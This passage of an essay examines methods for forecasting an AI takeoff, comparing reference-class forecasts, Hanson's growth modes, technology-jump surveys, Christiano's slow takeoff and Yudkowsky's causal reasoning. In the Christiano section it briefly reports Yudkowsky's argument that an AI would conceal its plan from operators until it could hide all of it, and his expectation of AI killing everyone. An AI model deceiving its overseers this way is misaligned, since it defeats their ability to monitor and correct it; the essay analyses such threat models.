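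The Edinburgh tram project ran 52 percent over budget after adjusting for inflation (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*). This is between the additions for a 50 percent and a 20 percent risk, so the warning in 2004 was sensible. But the 52 percent covers the whole project, not just the second line. A single project also can't show whether forecasts with a stated 20 percent risk fail one time in five, because testing that would take the results of many such forecasts.

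Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. Even that many may leave out the worst cases. In their class of 63 light-rail projects, about 6 percent had overruns of 143 percent or more. If the true rate is 6 percent, a random sample of 20 projects would contain no such case 29 percent of the time. A planner who relied on such a sample might conclude that extreme overruns don't happen.

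### When the method works

In the successful uses of the outside view, forecasters had a fair number of past cases, and much the same kind of process had produced each result. Their own forecasts also tended to be wrong in a known direction, and they could measure the results in days or pounds.

Without many cases, a forecaster can't tell a typical result from an unusual one. Even a thousand cases may be misleading if the process that produced them differs from the one being forecast. In the experiments, the outside view helped mainly by removing optimism, so there is less reason to expect it to beat detailed forecasts when nobody knows whether those are too high or too low. Forecasters also can't check whether the method worked unless they agree on how to measure the result.

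A new kind of project can still meet these conditions. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people running them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first metro. The planners are inexperienced, so they are especially likely to be optimistic, but they can compare their project with metros in other cities. He adds that it is harder to choose a reference class for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view may fail to predict results more extreme than anything in the record.

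A takeoff would involve an unfamiliar technology, and the result in dispute is more extreme than anything on record. The outside view's success with roads and student essays is therefore weak evidence that it would work here, though this doesn't make a takeoff likely.

### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky explored the limits of the method in his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. It opens with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*: sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other; life and death are opposites too, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must exist in the underworld.

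In Yudkowsky's version, a skeptic called Phaecrinon objects that dying is a different process from falling asleep. Plato, who in this version has heard of Kahneman's research, replies that pointing out differences is taking the inside view, as managers of late software projects do when they insist that their programmers are better.

Phaecrinon replies that engineers use inside views with great success. The first Moon landing had no precedents to count, so engineers had to calculate how their spacecraft would behave from what they knew about its parts. Plato answers that engineers have a long record of accurate calculations, so the outside view itself supports trusting them. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the rule "trust the outside view" has limits, and the two start to argue about where those limits are.

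Phaecrinon thinks the method works when similar internal causes produce the past and future cases. It works for Kahneman's team, which faced the same sorts of delays as other textbook teams, and for Christmas shopping, which changes little from year to year. But a person who always finishes shopping a day before Christmas shouldn't expect to finish a textbook a day before its deadline. The forecast gets weaker as the causes become less alike. For example, watching many people sleep for eight hours tells us a lot about how long the next person will sleep, less about how long a cat will, and very little about how long a dead person will stay dead.

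He also considers it a warning sign when several classes seem to fit equally well. A candle that burns out doesn't relight itself the next day. Plato thinks life self-evidently belongs with cycles such as sleep, not with candles. If someone else finds the candle a better comparison, each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, and neither can settle the matter. Phaecrinon suggests that they argue about what happens inside a living thing, because they might then at least find something to test.

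Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this would give accurate forecasts. He says that inside views of strange new processes are very uncertain, and justify even a tentative conclusion only when the reasons on one side are overwhelming. Sometimes, he adds, no method will work. Plato speaks last, and suggests that people who argue about causes may only end up agreeing on something foolish, when either of two conflicting outside views would have been more reliable. Yudkowsky does not answer this suggestion.

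The dialogue makes a good case that similar causes matter, but the argument it uses as an example is easy to refute. Plato infers the nature of death from a loose resemblance to sleep, which would not pass Flyvbjerg's first step, so his failure is little evidence against someone who has carefully collected data on many past innovations. One commenter complained that the dialogue implicitly treated studies of social transitions as surface analogies no more trustworthy than Plato's.

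Another commenter separated the question of how powerful AI can become from the question of how much progress one small team will make towards it, and thought the outside view was much better suited to the second. That seems right, because we can look up what happened to the many small teams that have tried to build ambitious technologies, but there is no similar record of what happens after a machine takes over research.

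### "My project is different"

Plato's best argument in the dialogue is that if we let people reject a comparison by pointing out differences, everyone with a failing project will do so. Phaecrinon answers that some differences are obvious, since anyone can see that writing a textbook is harder than Christmas shopping. Plato says this is hindsight. The first person to write a textbook might have reasoned that shoppers face crowds and traffic, while a writer controls his own work and so should finish even earlier.

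There is good evidence that people make this excuse. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished late and another when a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and project-specific causes for their own lateness than for their friend's. Students who explain each delay this way have no reason to expect a delay on the next project.

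Such excuses may also hurt performance. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. This doesn't prove that the belief causes the poor results, because unusual projects may be harder. Either way, a manager's claim that a project is unique gives us no reason to expect it to do better than average.

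But the claim that a case is different is sometimes right, even if people make it too often. One way to judge it is to ask whether earlier cases had the same supposed difference. Many late software projects had managers who believed in their programmers, and some of those programmers were excellent. The record already includes the effect of good programmers, so a manager who mentions them adds little. By contrast, none of Plato's sleepers was dead, so observations of sleep don't include the effect of dying.

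Yudkowsky's claim about self-improving AI is more like the second case, because human minds did the research behind every earlier innovation. Past innovations can't show that this difference is unimportant, but they also can't show that it leads to an explosion, so Yudkowsky still has to provide his own evidence. Similarly, Flyvbjerg lets managers add less to their cost estimates only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their predecessors did.

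### What people call an outside view

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo originally took "outside view" to mean a forecast from the statistics of a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he guesses that only about a fifth of the term's uses now involve such a forecast, and he argues that people should stop using it because it has come to cover so many kinds of reasoning. He thought the outside view would be much more useful for understanding AI takeoff if we had seen many takeoffs, so he found it exactly backwards when he came across the claim that we had to use it because nobody had seen one.

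The experiments support some of these uses much better than others.

| What people call an outside view | Example | What the planning research supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | About 40 percent of teams like ours gave up | Good support for removing optimism when there are many comparable cases, but less for making individual predictions accurate |
| Trend extrapolation | The world economy has grown steadily, so it will go on doing so | No direct support. Kahneman's team went wrong partly by extrapolating its own progress |
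| Analogy | AI is like a new intelligent species | No direct support, because there are few cases and the similarities are loose |
| Deference to experts | Most specialists expect it to take decades | Little support. Fox was as optimistic as his team until Kahneman asked about other teams |
| Distrust of strange or detailed arguments | This sounds like science fiction | Support only for distrusting detailed plans for one's own tasks, as with the Christmas shoppers |

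Any of these can be reasonable, but each needs its own evidence. A trend based on good data may predict the next few years well, and a patient is usually wise to trust a doctor. Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify whatever else they are doing. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a set of past cases in mind or may only find the idea weird, and the listener can't tell which.

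The term "inside view" is just as broad. Kokotajlo found people using it for detailed causal models, intuition, and trusting a few respected friends. He listed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting AI timelines under both "inside view" and "outside view" because he had heard people describe it both ways.

Some reviewers of his post wanted to keep the terms. One answered that people also misuse words like "truth", and that it is enough to ask what a speaker means. Another kept using both terms for a difference that does seem real, between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but without assuming that science had shown the first to be better. This second reviewer also felt that calling Hanson's projection from farming and industry to AI an "outside view" had overstated how strong its reasoning was. The projection rests on so few earlier jumps in growth that it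 is closer to an analogy than to a forecast based on Flyvbjerg's 172 roads.

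## Which past cases have been used to forecast takeoff

Hanson's forecast of another jump in growth is the best-known outside view of a takeoff. People have also based forecasts on the history of inventions, Moore's Law, world population and failed religious prophecies. The predictions range from an economy that doubles every few weeks to no takeoff at all.

### Hanson's growth modes

In June 2008, five months before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson published a post called "Outside View of Singularity". Yudkowsky quotes part of it in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson counted perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth had appeared with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He had worked out most of the figures ten years earlier.

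Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into growth modes, long eras in which world output doubles at a steady rate. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so he used estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced roughly twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with estimates from genetics, which suggested a population of about 10,000 two million years ago. He fitted a curve to 54 data points. For the time before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains.

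| What grew | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunters | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152× |
| Farmers | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 246× |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144× |

Hanson then assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as one of the earlier modes had. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the earlier speedups of 246 and 144 gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, so he expected the next economy to double about every two weeks.

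The 6.3-year doubling time is much shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy was taking to double when he wrote. On his curve, the change from farming to industry is very gradual and was still going on, so growth had not yet reached its full industrial speed. The industrial mode in the table is therefore partly a forecast. It has been a poor one so far, because doubling every 6.3 years requires growth of almost 12 percent a year, and world output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year this century.

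In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson used rounder numbers. Farming had grown about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. He concluded that a similar speed-up would cut the current doubling time of about 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Starting from 6.3 years would give 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which is close to his range.

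Hanson expected that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from the trend. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold.

He also expected the growth to be spread across the whole economy. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that small improvements come mostly from people who build and use things, not research laboratories. A system with many parts therefore tends to improve smoothly, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made.

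The growth data can't support this half of the forecast, because they are totals for the whole world. They would look the same whether thousands of villages or one empire had owned the farms. Other evidence about farming is also less reassuring than it sounds. Hanson describes how a few of the world's four million people settled down to farm, and how their communities soon made up most of the population. Many farming communities shared those gains, but the people who went on hunting mostly did not.

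### The emulation economy

A pattern in past growth does not explain what would cause the next jump, so Hanson looked for an innovation large enough to cause it. He ruled out anything that would improve only one sector. Manufacturing, for example, was less than 10 percent of the American economy, so even if it became free, the same resources would produce only about 11 percent more in total. By contrast, wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson considered human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the whole economy.

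He thought the most likely way to end this shortage was to copy brains. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, and combine the scan with models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the resulting software would behave like the person, even if nobody understood how the mind works. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

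But machines have been taking over human work for centuries without causing such a jump. Hanson explained this by comparing tasks to land and machines to a rising sea, with the tasks that machines do better than people under water. When the sea floods another task, people move to tasks on higher ground, where their work often becomes more valuable, as car designers' work did once machines could assemble cars. Emulations would all have roughly human abilities, so they could take over a huge number of tasks at about the same cost, as if a small further rise in the sea flooded a whole plateau.

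Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

1. Making a machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a person. He thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. Computing has long become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would now fall at the same pace.
3. A larger and faster-growing market for computers would pay for more work on improving them.

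Suppose an emulated worker earns $100,000 a year after running costs, and a computer that can run another copy costs $50,000. Each worker can pay for a new one in six months, so the workforce can double every six months. For it to double every month, the computer would have to cost about $8,300. In practice, each worker's earnings would fall as the number of copies grew, and the number of chip factories and power stations would have to keep doubling too.

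The forecast doesn't require machines that are smarter than people. Hanson said it doesn't depend on how quickly machine intelligence improves, so the economy he described could take off without an intelligence explosion. He expected the benefits to go to everyone who owned land or businesses that built, maintained or supplied the machines. Human wages might fall too low to live on, but a small share of so much wealth would be enough for a comfortable life.

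This part of Hanson's case is an inside view, because he reasons from how labor markets and computers work. It also depends on how widely people own the emulations. Hanson expected strong security to prevent illegal copies, but the same security would let a company that had trained the best emulated worker in some field keep it to itself.

### How much can three or four jumps tell us?

In a comment collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected that human history contains only two such transitions, to farming and to industry. He asked why anyone should assume there will be more, or that they will follow a simple mathematical rule. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that one can't just assume the present growth rate will continue forever either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. That is true, but there may still be too little data to trust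 the model's results.

Hanson's own paper shows that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. He also tried adding four steadily growing quantities together, which fitted the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. But this curve split the industrial era in two, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, so the four speed-ups were 148-fold, 267-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up resembles one of these, the economy will double every five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years, respectively. Hanson preferred the other curve partly because he could not say what the 58-year mode was.

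A rough calculation shows how wide a range of forecasts so few cases allow. It assumes that the sizes of the speed-ups, counted in doublings, all come from one normal distribution. For the three speed-ups on Hanson's preferred curve, the standard formula for a 95 percent prediction range puts the next doubling time between three days and eight weeks. For the four on the other curve, the range runs from three hours to more than 400 years, and the upper end would be a dramatic slowdown.

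Hanson also tested both curves on data that ended in 1900. The sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The curve he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth. It had put the arrival of the industrial mode at 2060 instead of 2020, and he concluded that its estimates of timing were less reliable than its estimates of speed. His dates for the next transition varied even more, from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve and the past mode he used for comparison.

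His forecasts of speed also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email of 5 June 1998, Hanson gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In a later version of the paper on growth modes, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay he dated 1 June 1998, he used a different model, based on investment, and put the change about a century and a half away.

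Another difficulty is that the same event can be a precedent for different things. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky agreed that farming was a watershed, but he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He was interested in how settled farming led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Output jumped when farming began, but someone measuring the growth of knowledge might put the important jump thousands of years later.

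Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but that ignoring the patterns seemed foolish too. His growth modes are good evidence that the whole economy's growth rate can rise more than a hundredfold, because this has happened, but much weaker evidence for any particular doubling time.

### Sudden jumps in technology

The history of technology offers many more cases than the history of growth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) summarizes a search by the research group AI Impacts for past inventions that suddenly put some measure of progress far ahead of its trend. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If ships had been getting one mile per hour faster every decade and a new ship was five miles per hour faster than any other, that would be a 50-year jump.

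In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. The researchers called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend, which is often hard to judge when the older data are sparse. They examined 38 trends and found ten events that had caused large, robust jumps, including these:

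| Event | Measure | Previous record | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Fastest passenger liner | About four times as fast |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power compared with the same weight of TNT | About 2× | About 4,500× |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |

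About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one such jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested them as likely examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post also gives a share of 8 percent, on the assumption that only a third of these were large and robust by AI Impacts' standard.

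Even with an agreed list of jumps, the forecast depends on the question. On average, each trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, which gives a forecast of about 2 percent for a jump in AI over the next twenty years. But these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends, and that is the forecast if the question is whether AI will pass a particular level of ability in a jump.

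Neither number applies easily to AI, because AI progresses so fast. If software efficiency triples every year, a ten-year jump would make software 59,000 times as efficient at once. An overnight tenfold improvement would shock everyone in the field, but it would be only about two years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, but this doesn't rule out a smaller jump that would matter for a takeoff.

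The causes of the jumps may be more useful than the percentages. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When one could, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected years of improvements at once. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes and asking when they would have enough range. Research AI might make a similar jump if one last step that required humans were holding it back.

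Large jumps aren't always important, though. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years because not enough people needed a ship that big. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Sharp changes in the *rate* of progress may matter more. Grace counted 15 trends with such a change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She warned that this was a quick observation and needed checking.

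The survey also did not measure how long anyone stayed ahead. A single project often made the jump, as the Manhattan Project did with nuclear weapons, but in 1919 several teams had been preparing to fly the Atlantic. A large jump may give its maker a large lead, but it doesn't show that the maker can use that lead to make the next jump.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" that AI would probably transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an *Astral Codex Ten* post summarizing his later exchange with Yudkowsky, calls him Hanson's successor as the leading gradualist. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He similarly expected output to double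 over eight years before it doubled in two.

The four-year doubling in Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate and the fastest in history. AI Impacts contrasts his definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already speed up growth and give its owners much of the same military power. He thought there would probably be years between AI that could raise growth to 50 percent a year and AI that could raise it to 100 percent. On this view, the makers of the most powerful AI would face rivals who were nearly as powerful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

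The precedents here are ordinary products, which usually have slightly worse predecessors that are nearly as useful. Humans seem to be an exception, since chimpanzees have very similar brains but can do almost nothing that modern economies need. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an ability can change suddenly when nobody is trying to improve it, whereas companies will try to make every AI as useful as possible.

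When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He argued that an hour before Fermi's nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but none was a working aircraft that simply flew more slowly. He also asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

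He gave other reasons to expect thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of a plan from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of it, so it would do nothing noticeable until it could do a great deal. He also repeated that humans had no experience with an AI that could improve its own design, copy itself and test the changes.

On chimpanzees, he objected that Christiano had found a difference between evolution and engineering but had not shown that it would make progress smooth. Humans separated from chimpanzees through a fairly small number of genetic changes, and brains that evolved to chip stone tools could later design nuclear power plants. Small changes to a mind can therefore sometimes produce a wide range of new abilities. AI researchers might also come across such a change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

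The survey of technological jumps supports Christiano on one point, that progress is smoother when many people are trying to achieve it. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps of all kinds, while other trends had 0.7. Among measures of performance, those close to the main purpose of an activity jumped less than those of secondary features. But people cared about transatlantic speed, and it jumped anyway because of a threshold in range. AI companies will be trying to make their products useful, but that doesn't remove every threshold.

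Yudkowsky's objection to measuring a takeoff by world output is harder to answer. He expected output to grow by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because laws and bureaucracy would keep most AI out of the economy. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that approval and production took up the rest of the time. If AI got gradually better at research for ten years but regulations kept it out of hospitals, factories and schools, output would barely change. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test, even though the technology had improved slowly.

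Past transitions include both fast and slow takeoffs, so they don't settle which kind is normal either. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over some period before it first doubles in a quarter of that time. Because the test compares relative speeds, we can apply it to any era. On Hanson's preferred curve, output doubled within 1,100 years around the rise of farming but had not doubled in any complete 4,400-year period before that, so farming was a fast takeoff. The Industrial Revolution was a slow one, since output doubled in about 200 years and then in about 100 before it first doubled in 40. Kokotajlo, who searched the record for fast takeoffs, also describes a case that almost qualified. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, following 1,200 years without a doubling, but an earlier 1,200-year period had contained one.

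### Moore's Law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the long exponential growth of computing power. In Hanson's summary of Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected an ordinary desktop computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain around the mid-2020s. Computers might then replace most human labor.

The data behind the trend are much better than the data on prehistoric output, but they measure hardware. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs software that makes it think, and we can't predict from past chip speeds when anyone will write it.

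Extending the same trend past that point gives a fairly calm takeoff. If computer speed keeps doubling every 18 months, machine minds will become about a hundred times faster in ten years, and chip makers all over the world will share the improvement. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky objects to extending the trend to a time when machines do the research, because people produced all of the earlier progress.

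### Growth that accelerates throughout history

Hanson's curve has long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Another possibility is that growth has been accelerating all along. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate of output *Y* is

*a* × *Y*^*B*,

where *a* sets the pace and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above 0, each doubling takes 1/2^*B* times as long as the one before. When *B* is 1, for example, every doubling takes half as long as the last, just as in Yudkowsky's story of engineers who run on their own chips, and output becomes infinite at a definite date.

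In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On average, each doubling took about 55 percent as long as the one before. If this trend had continued after 1975, output would have become infinite around 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer.

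The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, published the best-known forecast of this kind in 1960, using population instead of output. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* takes its title from the date on which it forecast that the human population would approach infinity. As of early October 2026, that date is about five weeks away and the population is a little over eight billion. Von Foerster didn't mean the forecast literally. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

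In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko describes his paper "The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions", which re-examined the pattern with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that population at first doubled about every 1,440 years, then gradually began to grow faster than exponentially, and accelerated further around 1700. This gradual change doesn't fit well with a farming era in which growth stayed at one steady rate for thousands of years.

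Growth may have accelerated because more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 and checked whether isolated societies with larger populations had made faster technological progress. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could restore it, because an economy that can replace workers with machines can turn its wealth into more researchers again. Growth could then return to its old accelerating path.

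The historical evidence for this path is disputed. Ben Garfinkel reviewed what is known about growth before modern times in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In a reply, another researcher warned that readers might think Garfinkel had rejected all accelerating growth, when some of his arguments applied only when *B* is 1. The researcher also complained that people on every side rarely measured how well their curves fitted the data. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published an analysis of the same long record, whose author concluded that the range of possible futures is wide and includes collapse.

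Some economists doubt that steady growth is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, tends to rise by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern across countries and periods, and the pattern matched professional forecasters' predictions.

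Philippon's model also has rare breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gain became larger. Someone who takes these breaks as the relevant past cases would expect growth to step up occasionally, but would have little reason to expect an economy that doubles every few weeks.

### Failed prophecies and new kinds of designer

A LessWrong user called taw proposed the simplest reference class: beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. People have held such beliefs many times, and according to taw they have been wrong every time. Taw argues that the belief in an intelligence explosion belongs to the same class, so we should dismiss it.

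A record of only failed prophecies doesn't show that the next one has no chance of coming true. If 100 independent prophecies have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, since at that rate all 100 would fail about 5 percent of the time. The record also can't include a correct prophecy of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

The count also depends on which cases belong in the class. People have correctly predicted some enormous changes, and the farming and industrial revolutions both brought a new world even if nobody predicted them. Other LessWrong users replied to taw that predictions of a future just like the past have an equally bad record. The failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust anyone who believes in a coming transformation mainly because it would be wonderful or terrible, but they are little help in judging a calculation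 of the returns to research.

Yudkowsky offered a reference class of his own to show how easily one can be found for any conclusion. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, since each introduced a new way of producing complicated things. Anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong both times. These cases also support the idea that gains would be local, since all known living things descend from a common ancestor and a single species produced all human technology. But there are only two of them, and both took a very long time to transform the planet. Yudkowsky didn't rely on the comparison, and he called trading such classes "reference class tennis".

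Here are the forecasts that follow from each class:

| Past cases | Forecast of speed | Forecast of locality |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | Output doubles every few weeks, or as slowly as every four years on his other curve | None from the data. Hanson expects the whole economy to share the gains, for other reasons |
| Jumps in technology | Usually gradual, with a large jump in at most about a third of trends | None. The survey did not record how long leads lasted |
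| Ordinary products, as Christiano sees them | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Shared with rivals whose AI is slightly worse |
| Moore's Law | Machine minds double in speed about every 18 months | Shared across the computer industry |
| Growth that always accelerates | Each doubling is shorter than the last, until something stops it | None. The data are world totals |
| Additive growth | Steady gains, with a rare step up | None |
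| Failed prophecies | No takeoff | No takeoff |
| Origin of life and of human design | A complete break with earlier rates of change | One lineage or species takes over |

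## Weak predictions from causal models

Past cases support forecasts ranging from no takeoff to an economy that doubles every few weeks. Yudkowsky preferred to ask what causes progress and accept a vaguer forecast. He explained this method in *The Weak Inside View* (18 November 2008), one of the posts that he and Hanson published as a book.

The post grew out of a conversation at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted observed growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought his theory should produce numbers. Years earlier he had used Moore's Law to estimate when computers would match the human brain. He gave this up when he realized that the computing power an AI needs depends on how well it is designed, which nobody can predict from hardware trends.

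In the post he divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- If every part of a system behaves in a precisely predictable way, people can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. Engineers do this when they check a chip design before making the chip. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view.
- If there are many past cases with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view works better.
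- If the causes themselves have changed, both of these methods fail. The best remaining option is to model the new causes and draw loose conclusions, and only on questions where the support is lopsided, meaning that nearly all the reasons point the same way. He called this the weak inside view.

He thought self-improving AI was a problem of the third kind. He wrote that his theory could support a claim such as "Things should speed up here", but not a claim that the doubling time should halve. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could predict how long an AI would take to solve a problem, because that depends on solutions nobody has found yet. Similarly, if you send ten people instead of one to search a house for lost keys, you can expect to get them back sooner, but you can't say how soon without knowing where the keys are.

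### When to distrust a trend

Yudkowsky decided whether to extend a trend by asking what produces it, which he called the trend's causal generator. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. But if the generator was going to change and a forecast didn't describe the change, he distrusted the forecast and called it a "surface" extrapolation.

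In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky recalls questioning Ray Kurzweil about such a forecast in 2001. Kurzweil's graph showed a $1,000 computer becoming as powerful as one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all at the pace of Moore's Law. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend made by humans to a time when far more powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of those minds. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the minds' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his view since.

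It isn't always clear what counts as a change in a trend's causes. The trend in computing power had already continued through several kinds of hardware, so Kurzweil could argue that it survives such changes. Yudkowsky could answer that human brains had designed all of that hardware. Hanson's growth modes are harder to dismiss this way, because animal brains, hunting, farming and industry had very different causes. If the speed-ups were similar anyway, the next one might be similar too, even if its cause is different.

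Yudkowsky asked why the earlier transitions had been similar and whether the same causes were still at work. With only three speed-ups, the similarity could be luck. Hanson relied on the pattern less than his critics sometimes assume. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it did not continue, Hanson put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half.

### Minds a million times faster

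Yudkowsky imagined replacing the engineers behind Moore's Law with minds that think a million times faster, to show how much a change of generator could matter. According to the 2013 report, he chose this number because neurons fire only 2 to 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics allows thinking at least a million times as fast as ours. A mind at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours.

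Suppose such minds design chips, and chip speed still doubles every 18 months, as it did under human engineers. Each doubling then takes the minds 1.5 million years of their own time. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if they made slower progress than humans. Even for progress to stay the same, chip design would have to become a million times harder just as the new minds took over. He thought it might well become much harder later, but the minds would keep whatever they had gained before then.

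A deliberately pessimistic example supports him. Suppose that thinking is the only thing that takes time, that each doubling of chip speed needs twice as much thinking as the one before, and that the minds doing it never get faster or more numerous. The first doubling takes 47 seconds and the twentieth takes about nine months, but chips still become a million times faster in 19 months. The next doubling takes another 19 months, and after that progress is slower than it ever was under Moore's Law.

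Yudkowsky set two conditions for trusting a weak inside view over a surface extrapolation. The model must describe deeper causes, and the evidence must favor one direction strongly enough. His example meets the first condition because it describes the engineers who produce the trend. It also seems to meet the second, since harder problems and slow experiments would shrink the speed-up but not turn it into a slowdown.

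One reader of the post suggested that progress could slow down without competition, which has driven much of the progress in chips. An AI without rivals might use its first chips for a century before it saw a reason to improve them. The prediction therefore holds only if everything else stays the same, including the desire for better chips.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had already struggled with a trend whose causes changed. In the mid-twentieth century they observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This relationship, called the Phillips curve, seemed to let governments choose between lower unemployment and lower inflation.

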